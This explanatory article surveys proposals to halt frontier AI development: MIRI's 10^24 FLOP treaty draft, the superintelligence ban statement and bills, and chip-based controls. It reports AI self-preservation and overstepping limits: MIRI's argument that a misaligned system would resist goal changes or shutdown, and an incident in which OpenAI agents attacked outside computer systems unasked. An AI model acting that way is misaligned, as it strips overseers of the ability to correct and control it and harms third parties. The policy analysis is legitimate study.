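# Arguments for Halting Frontier AI Scaling Well Before Superintelligence

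## What are frontier scaling, superintelligence and a halt?

Some researchers and campaigners fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they want governments to stop developers now from making general-purpose AI more capable. This halt would come well before superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their main reason for stopping early is that nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, the capability level beyond which an AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up in 2000. Other people with much the same fear would forbid only superintelligence, or would let AI advance further and stop closer to the danger threshold.

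### How a frontier model gets its abilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model rather than programming its abilities line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings called weights, and run it over enormous quantities of text. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. After trillions of fragments, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, and doing that well takes a good deal of knowledge and skill.

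This first stage is pretraining. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems, such as those in mathematics or programming. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Recent gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment.

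The result is a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that work, with no explanation of why they work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, stresses that nobody can therefore open up a model and set its goals by hand.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the pretraining stage is

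training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments.

Training a network with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Scaling means making models more capable by raising these quantities. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The largest training run in its published findings, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Figures for many other models are missing or uncertain because their developers do not publish them.

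Capability also grows without extra compute, because better algorithms, data and training techniques yield a more capable model from the same number of operations. This is called algorithmic progress, and its speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. An often-cited study covering 2012 to 2023 put the yearly fall at about threefold for pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's figure includes post-training and concerns how little compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached, so it does not measure quite the same thing as the threefold estimate.

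The spread in these estimates matters a lot for anyone who wants to halt AI by capping compute. Suppose a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the law allows only 10^24. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the ability can be reached within the cap after a little more than four years. At tenfold it takes two years, and at 60-fold about thirteen months. A compute cap with no limit on algorithmic research therefore only delays the ability, and the length of the delay is uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

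### Superintelligence, alignment and takeoff

Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) requires only that it outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is weaker than either and usually means a system at about human level across cognitive tasks.

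Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It has two parts: choosing a goal that would be safe to give the system, and instilling that goal rather than a similar one. MIRI regards the second as the more basic obstacle. Training rewards outward behaviour, and different inner goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It could be quick, because AI that can do AI research would help build its successor, which would be even better at that research. Scher and colleagues think this loop might take months or a few years. In a discontinuous takeoff, capability would jump above its earlier trend.

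Many researchers think a misaligned superintelligence could be a mistake that nobody can correct. MIRI argues that a system able to complete long, difficult tasks has to be good at getting round obstacles. If its goal is wrong, people trying to change the goal or switch the system off are obstacles too, since most goals are likelier to be achieved if the system keeps running with the goal intact. Skill in pursuing an objective is enough to make a system resist them, even without a survival instinct. Developers can retrain a weak system that resists, but they may be unable to retrain one that outclasses them at strategy, persuasion and hacking. They get today's models to behave by trial and error, and that method fails once a single error can end human control. MIRI adds that many of the relevant problems do not appear in weaker systems, which leaves developers little chance to practise solving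 them.

The likelihood of this is heavily disputed. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperforms humans at every task. They also cite an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. One critic, replying to MIRI online in 2024, put the chance of extinction below 20% and complained that MIRI's case rests on analogies and makes few predictions that anyone could check before a catastrophe. That complaint is fair against the 90% figure but weaker against the policy, because Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would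 justify a halt. Estimates of overall risk also do not identify the capability level at which the risk begins.

### Three places to stop

People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what to prohibit and when. Three positions recur.

An *early halt* stops general capability gains now, well below any level considered superintelligent. MIRI's draft agreement, the clearest example, would have governments forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure, and restrict research into better algorithms.

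A *superintelligence ban* is defined by the outcome it is meant to prevent, and it leaves less capable general AI lawful. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for such a ban until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

In a *late halt*, AI keeps advancing, usually slowly and under supervision, and stops just below the level judged too dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published one such scenario, Plan A, in July 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. They then use AI systems of that level to work on alignment, and superintelligence follows around 2040.

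None of the three is a plan to give up superintelligence permanently. MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

The positions also overlap. A ban on superintelligence needs a rule for deciding which training runs are lawful, and a cautious enough rule amounts to an early halt. The AI Futures Project does not want to wait until the 2030s to begin. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for negotiating with China. The resulting deal could be Plan A or Plan S, the group's name for an international shutdown of AI progress. So someone can favour stopping today and a late halt as the long-run arrangement.

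### From the pause letter to "pacing"

The public argument began on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter was narrower than its reputation, because it expressly called for only a step back from ever-larger and less predictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

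Later that year the Center for Effective Altruism's Ben West hosted a debate on pausing among people who nearly all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump when it ended. Another was that only the most careful companies would comply, and they would lose ground to the rest.

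Two of the alternatives proposed at the time anticipated the present split. Advocates of a "total stop" thought AI might become too dangerous even to test. Advocates of a "surgical pause" thought a six-month pause would do the most good in the last six months before dangerous AI, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced models to study. The weakness of the surgical pause, already clear then, was that it works only if someone can tell when those months have arrived.

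MIRI came to favour a total stop, though it was founded to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that theory, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that their main research push had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now come before research, because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than staff had expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that technical research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term.

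In May 2024 MIRI said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also made a less dramatic request, that governments and laboratories prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later if they decide to.

The October 2025 statement aimed for a much wider coalition, and more than 134,000 people have since signed it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei was among them, and in September published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing slower capability gains but no halt. Amodei argued there that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them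 about aligning dangerous ones.

Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland replied the next day, estimating that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate somewhat understated the effect.

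### Where AI stands in December 2026

Nobody has built superintelligence, but frontier models already exceed human ability in a growing number of fields. Commenting on the July statement, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI listed superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics among their achievements. Amodei wrote in September that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Control has not kept pace. In one incident this year, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

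A halt agreed now would leave the world with far stronger AI than the 2023 signatories envisaged when they set their limit at GPT-4. Amodei said in November that models cannot yet build their own successors without human involvement, though they may be able to in the near future. Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research.

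## What would MIRI's early halt stop, and what is the argument for it?

MIRI's draft agreement would ban new training runs at a scale that dozens of existing models have already passed. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a MIRI post from November 2025, says that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns MIRI. MIRI wants the limit that low because of uncertainty about the models that come next.

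### The argument in five steps

1. Crossing the danger threshold is irreversible. Yudkowsky argued in TIME in March 2023 that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try learn nothing from the mistake, because they are dead. Takeoff speed matters here: a slow passage to superintelligence might leave people time to correct a partial failure.

2. Nobody knows where the threshold lies. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that humanity is "flying blind" about such thresholds. The premise depends on whether a small gain in capability can bring a large jump in danger, and on how well researchers can predict new abilities from scale.

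3. No reliable alarm will sound before a model crosses it. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. On warning shots, meaning harmful incidents short of catastrophe, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers only a "maybe". The premise fails if tests can show that a model is close to dangerous, or if visible accidents come early enough for people to act on them.

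4. Controls are far harder once a dangerous model exists. Until then, governments have to watch large training runs. Afterwards they also have to watch everyone who might run the model. Takeoff speed bears on this premise too, and so does the case for a late halt, whose supporters expect to keep control of AI well beyond today's level.

5. So the line must lie well below any plausible threshold. Someone who accepts everything up to this point still has to ask how wide a safety margin an unknown threshold calls for, and what stopping early costs.

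Not knowing where the threshold lies would not by itself justify an early halt, because a government could let training continue and stop it at the first warning sign. That plan fails only if no warning comes, or if it comes when control is already being lost. So a critic who trusts capability tests to give that warning can agree that nobody knows where the threshold lies and still reject the case for an early halt.

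Yudkowsky and Soares expect a slow takeoff to end just as badly as a fast one, so their argument does not assume a fast one. They think the possibility of a fast takeoff is the reason to act soon, because there may be little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

### What the draft agreement prohibits

Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that forbids any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size cost about a million dollars in late 2025. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their training code, their data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Developers would not need permission for runs below 10^22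 FLOP, a size at which models have so far looked innocuous.

Existing models would stay in use, even those above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so no government could recall them. Governments can prevent large improvements, so the draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new ones. People could keep using current versions of ChatGPT indefinitely, but OpenAI could not train a much better successor.

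The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. It doesn't restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. The technical body can also let narrow systems like self-driving cars exceed the compute cap under supervision.

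Signatories would make the limits checkable by tracking AI chips and moving every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) into monitored facilities. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be hard for a court to establish that a half-finished model was going to meet that definition, so the draft creates a legal presumption that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues present the whole scheme as one way of putting the Statement on Superintelligence into practice, though signatories who like the current rate of progress might not expect the statement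 to be applied this way.

The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving such problems, a settled consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, which is a real gap but a common one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke also describes a trade-off. Expert agreement that the risk has fallen is close to what signatories care about but hard to verify, while an expiry date is easy to verify but may have nothing to do with the risk. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start sets the conditions for going further.

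### Why the line is at 10^24 FLOP

MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. Developers can estimate compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check it, though compute tracks capability only roughly.

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. A cap that is too low would give up a great deal of value, but one that is too high could be fatal, and MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notably dangerous system. MIRI also thought frontier models in late 2025 might already be close to some dangerous abilities, because AI companies had begun saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices seeking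 biological or chemical weapons.

From this they conclude that the limit should be conservative. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison is partly fair, but it assumes the driver is sure there is a cliff and loses little by stopping. It will not persuade people who doubt that scaling leads to catastrophe, or who expect others to keep scaling.

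The resulting cap is lower than the compute behind several models that were already in use in 2025:

| Model | Approximate training compute | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |

None of these was the most capable model of its day. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

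An unknown threshold gives no reason to prefer a cap of 10^24 to one of 10^23 or 10^25. The authors chose 10^24 because models at about this scale, built with the algorithms of 2025, appeared safe. But Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute without causing a catastrophe, so the track record alone could also justify a cap at that level. They argue for a lower cap because the frontier may be near something dangerous and algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect.

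One reader of MIRI's post objected that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No government could police runs of that size, so the reader wanted a plan that does not depend on policing them. MIRI concedes that adopting the cap would mean gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that illicit research could not bring the requirement below 10^22 FLOP.

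If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers could still train new models about as good as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at the start of the halt. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after proposing it. By then, a training run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, which is roughly the range of those two models.

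MIRI's own later estimate, that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year, implies that the cap weakens much faster. After one year at that rate, the same cap would be equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 terms, and a year has now passed. The estimate is about catching up to existing abilities, so it may overstate how quickly a capped developer could reach new ones. Even so, negotiators who wanted the original margin would probably need a lower cap today. The draft lets the technical body change the thresholds, but the United States or China could veto any change that lasts beyond thirty days.

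### Why a compute cap needs a research ban

Algorithmic progress wears away any fixed compute cap, even one set below what developers commonly use, as Finke also points out. If the cap is C and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

C × r^t

in today's terms. With the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP is worth 10^24 × 3^5, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, after five years. That is almost half of what xAI spent on Grok 4. The law would not have changed by a single digit, and a run costing about a million dollars at 2025 prices would produce something close to a 2025 frontier model.

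Governments could instead lower the cap each year to cancel out the progress. After five years the cap would have to be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold where monitoring begins under MIRI's draft. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster left unmonitored under the draft, could do that much training in about three days. After a few more years of lowering the cap, the authorities would be inspecting home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

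Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, according to a study the authors cite. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A review that adjusts the cap once a year could miss such a jump. A new approach to AI that needs few specialised chips would be even worse for a compute cap.

The drafters admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They believe it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant work, and they hope to keep the restriction narrow. That would be hard, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. Under the draft, officials would draw the boundary case by case.

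### Why not wait and stop later?

Scher and colleagues reject waiting to halt development until AI looks more dangerous, chiefly because nobody has a reliable method for predicting when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. A government that waited might therefore see no clear sign that it was time to stop.

Even if a government noticed the danger promptly, its job would be harder than it is now. The draft agreement provides for checks on whether chips are training new models, but leaves ordinary use of existing models alone. Once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, authorities would also have to examine how everyone uses it. Models that can do AI research are especially difficult to control, because people can use them to find better algorithms and get around the limits on hardware.

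The authors judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have this ability. Amodei's account from September 2026, in which AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, suggests that their judgement is out of date. If so, they were right that delay makes control harder, but their draft may be out of date too. Beyond its limits on training and research, it does not check what existing models are used for, so it would need some version of the more invasive monitoring they hoped to avoid.

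They also argue that AI chips keep spreading and that states may start to build secret facilities. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, but a weaker reason to stop training now, since governments could set up the monitoring and keep training legal until they decide otherwise. MIRI asked for much the same thing in 2024 when it proposed an off-switch. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement that accompanied the book, considers this approach in its notes and advises against it. The drafters thought the situation was already out of hand and were not confident that it would become much clearer before it was too late. So the disagreement is again about whether a clear warning will come in time, and someone who expects the evidence to get clearer has a reason to build the off-switch and wait.

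Scher and colleagues doubt that later models will do the alignment research that people cannot, because an AI capable enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to rely on.

### Where other advocates draw the line

Others besides MIRI want a limit below the current frontier. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes to stop the training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter used the same reference point. Miotti (2023) published a full treaty text, written with Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

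| Proposal | Prohibited | Supervised | Existing models | Response to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Stay in use, with limited further training | Restrict the research |
| PauseAI | General models above 10^25 FLOP, above 10^12 weights, or expected to exceed a set capability, unless safety is guaranteed | Training above a size such as 10^9 weights needs approval | No recall; the pause covers training | Capability test; possible limits on publishing algorithms |
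| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Possession and use banned above the cap | Lower the cap at yearly reviews |

PauseAI's compute limit is ten times MIRI's, and both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fit beneath it. PauseAI's capability test is meant to catch such models. *Mitigating pause failures*, also from PauseAI, explains that changes in data, algorithms or the way people run a model can make small models dangerous too. In 2024 the test was whether developers expected the model to exceed GPT-4. By February 2025 PauseAI had replaced this with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Unlike a fixed limit on operations, such a test does not become outdated as algorithms improve. But someone has to forecast the score before training begins, and a high exam score is a poor guide to whether a model can escape human control.

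The Miotti and Wasil draft has the same headline number as MIRI's and is much stricter. At a threefold yearly improvement, 10^24 FLOP bought about nine times as much in November 2025 as it had in November 2023. The earlier treaty also prohibits the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. Read literally, that would have made everyone give up GPT-4. (Its lower line, at 10^21 FLOP, is called the "Danger Threshold", but it only marks where regulation begins.)

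It contains no ban on algorithmic research. It anticipates that dangerous systems will need less compute over time and relies on a conference in Geneva, held at least once a year, to revise the limits. Yudkowsky's TIME essay also called for lowering the ceiling as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 has to fall below 10^22 in a little over four years, and the states would have to agree on each reduction.

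Besides capping compute, Miotti's treaty would have states prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute went into them. A developer could therefore break the law with a training run far below 10^24 FLOP, but enforcing the ban would require someone to determine what the run had produced.

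## What would a ban on superintelligence alone do instead?

The best-known proposal to ban superintelligence alone is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments would keep it in place until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

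Lifting the ban would require both agreement among researchers and public support. The statement sets no date for this and doesn't name anyone to decide when both conditions have been met.

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release sets a lower threshold, requiring only most tasks. A ban using the press release's wording might prohibit a system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but could not learn an unfamiliar job, while a ban using the statement's wording might allow it.

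### Why aim at the outcome?

A ban on superintelligence itself would cover every route to it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A compute cap is indirect, so it also stops large training runs that would have been harmless, and it becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

A ban on superintelligence alone also leaves people the AI they find useful. Many of the signatories whom Hardin quotes want better tools for medicine, science and energy, and object only to machines that nobody can control. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. The post also argues that because the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, they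 should expect a reasonable ban to barely affect AI development in that time. This argument won't persuade someone who expects superintelligence by 2028, because they would expect the ban to restrict development almost immediately.

The statement would also shift the burden of proof. Regulators usually have to show that a product does harm before they can restrict it. Under the statement, the people who want to build superintelligence would have to convince everyone else that they can do it safely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, told the institute that this is hardly a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers think might cause extinction.

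One reader of thezvi's post reasonably asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions, scientific consensus and public support. Regulators license drugs and reactors on evidence of safety, without requiring either. Supporters of the ban can answer that no drug or reactor could kill everybody. But it would help if they specified what scientists have to agree on, because thezvi, for one, doubts that anyone can *prove* a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

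The fourth attraction is political, because people who disagree about present-day AI can still support a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. MIRI's Nate Soares signed despite preferring different wording. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the 5% that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But a person can want some regulation and still want the race, so the 64% is a better measure of opposition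 to it.

Support for a ban also crosses party lines in Britain. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP members, asked the prime minister to back a bill against developing, deploying or operating superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government does not support the bill.

Advocates hope for similar agreement between states. A guest commentary from the defence think tank RUSI proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere, on the grounds that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Miotti (2026) takes the same position in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. If governments believe that premise, they do share an interest in avoiding superintelligence itself, but a government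 could sincerely want to avoid it while also wanting to get closer to it than any other.

### Nobody can inspect a superintelligence in advance

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he mainly asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. Ball expects governments would end up creating an approved institution to build it, which would give the most powerful technology in the world to governments that already have armies and police.

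Ball said he would not have objected to a call never to build superintelligence. He objects to the "until", because it is hard to see how existing research could continue under a ban with that condition. Scientists have to study some systems to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the most informative ones may be those closest to what the ban forbids.

A ban on superintelligence alone would have an enforcement problem from the first day. An inspector cannot tell whether a half-finished training run will produce a superintelligence. Because the law forbids only the finished system, the inspector would have to wait until there is one to test, and by then it may be too late to enforce anything.

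Tegmark replied to Ball that campaigners could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly argued that people first establish that they share a goal and then work out specific plans. This seems right as a defence of signing the statement, but it leaves open what a legislature should enact. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police. An inspector who reaches a factory a month late can still send the child home, but discovering a superintelligence a month late could be fatal to the human race.

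Labour laws suggest a way forward. They use an age limit, a crude number that inspectors can check, as a proxy for what legislators care about. A ban on superintelligence also needs a checkable proxy, and it has to be one that appears early.

### Banning the precursors

Such a ban would usually prohibit abilities that a system would acquire on the way to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from Andrea Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, begins with measures meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the prohibition from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, while scientists developed ways to measure intelligence and to build AI that is safe by design. *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* is a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the plan. In it, Miotti discussed the dangers of self-improving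 AI and of "unbounded" AI, which roughly means systems whose abilities nobody can put a limit on beforehand. The episode also covered the monitoring of training runs.

AI that improves AI is an obvious target for a ban because it could start the feedback loop that leads to superintelligence. Developers can, in principle, test for this ability while a system is still far from superhuman at everything else, so a ban can apply before anyone builds superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti argued that governments should pass such a law now rather than wait for another warning shot.

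A precursor ban overcomes the verification objection only if the banned ability appears before the danger does and someone is testing for it at the time. The ban would fail if a model jumped past the precursor stage in one training run, or if a test missed an ability the model had.

The ban would also be hard to draft. AI has helped build AI for years, if programming assistants count. In 2024, a group of scientists that included Turing Award winners proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. It is unclear whether a company would meet that condition by having an employee approve each step of a process that the employee barely understands.

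The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on how the law defines the term. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for such a ban in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is a much lower threshold than outperforming all humans at essentially everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet it.

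The bill would also ban systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that it lists six "precursor" characteristics, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. By the sponsors' own account, then, the bill would outlaw models in use now.

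Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but this criticism is sound. Oddly, it means that a bill with "superintelligence" in its title would make it a crime to possess some models people already have, while Scher and colleagues, who want an early halt, would let people keep them.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill's sponsors paired a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the most advanced AI, which would last until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, though it is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

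In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That would leave more of today's AI legal. The bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill doesn't do, and a definition would be hard to write because AI already seems to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Legislators could ban only systems that design and build better AI without human researchers. That would leave today's models legal, but it would also put the legal limit much closer to the event legislators fear.

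### Aguirre's combination of three properties

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, approaches the definition differently. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many subjects and adapting to new ones) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with all three at or above the level of the most capable humans could replace people outright. A system that lacks any one of them is "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable and still stay under human control. For example, a program that outplays every human at chess is intelligent but not general.

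This is useful guidance for developers, who can keep making AI more powerful if they limit its autonomy, generality or intelligence. It is less useful as a legal boundary because a model's autonomy can change after training ends. Someone can take a general, intelligent model that waits for instructions and add software that lets it pursue a task alone for hours. In March 2025, Aguirre thought autonomy was lagging behind the other two properties. That is difficult to maintain after this year's attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems.

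In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that governments should prohibit some things, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage the powerful general AI that already exists. Prohibitions need crisp definitions and practical verification, and computation is easier to measure than intelligence, so Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the compute used to train a model and on the compute used to run it. The cap on running is a significant addition because MIRI's draft mostly leaves the use of existing models alone. It would limit how fast a system could operate as well as how capable it could become.

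Features built into AI chips could help enforce the caps. A chip could be built to work only in an approved location, or to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also need a new licence after a set number of operations, so a regulator could switch a model off by declining to renew the licence. Many phones already use related hardware to block unapproved software and to stop thieves from using stolen phones.

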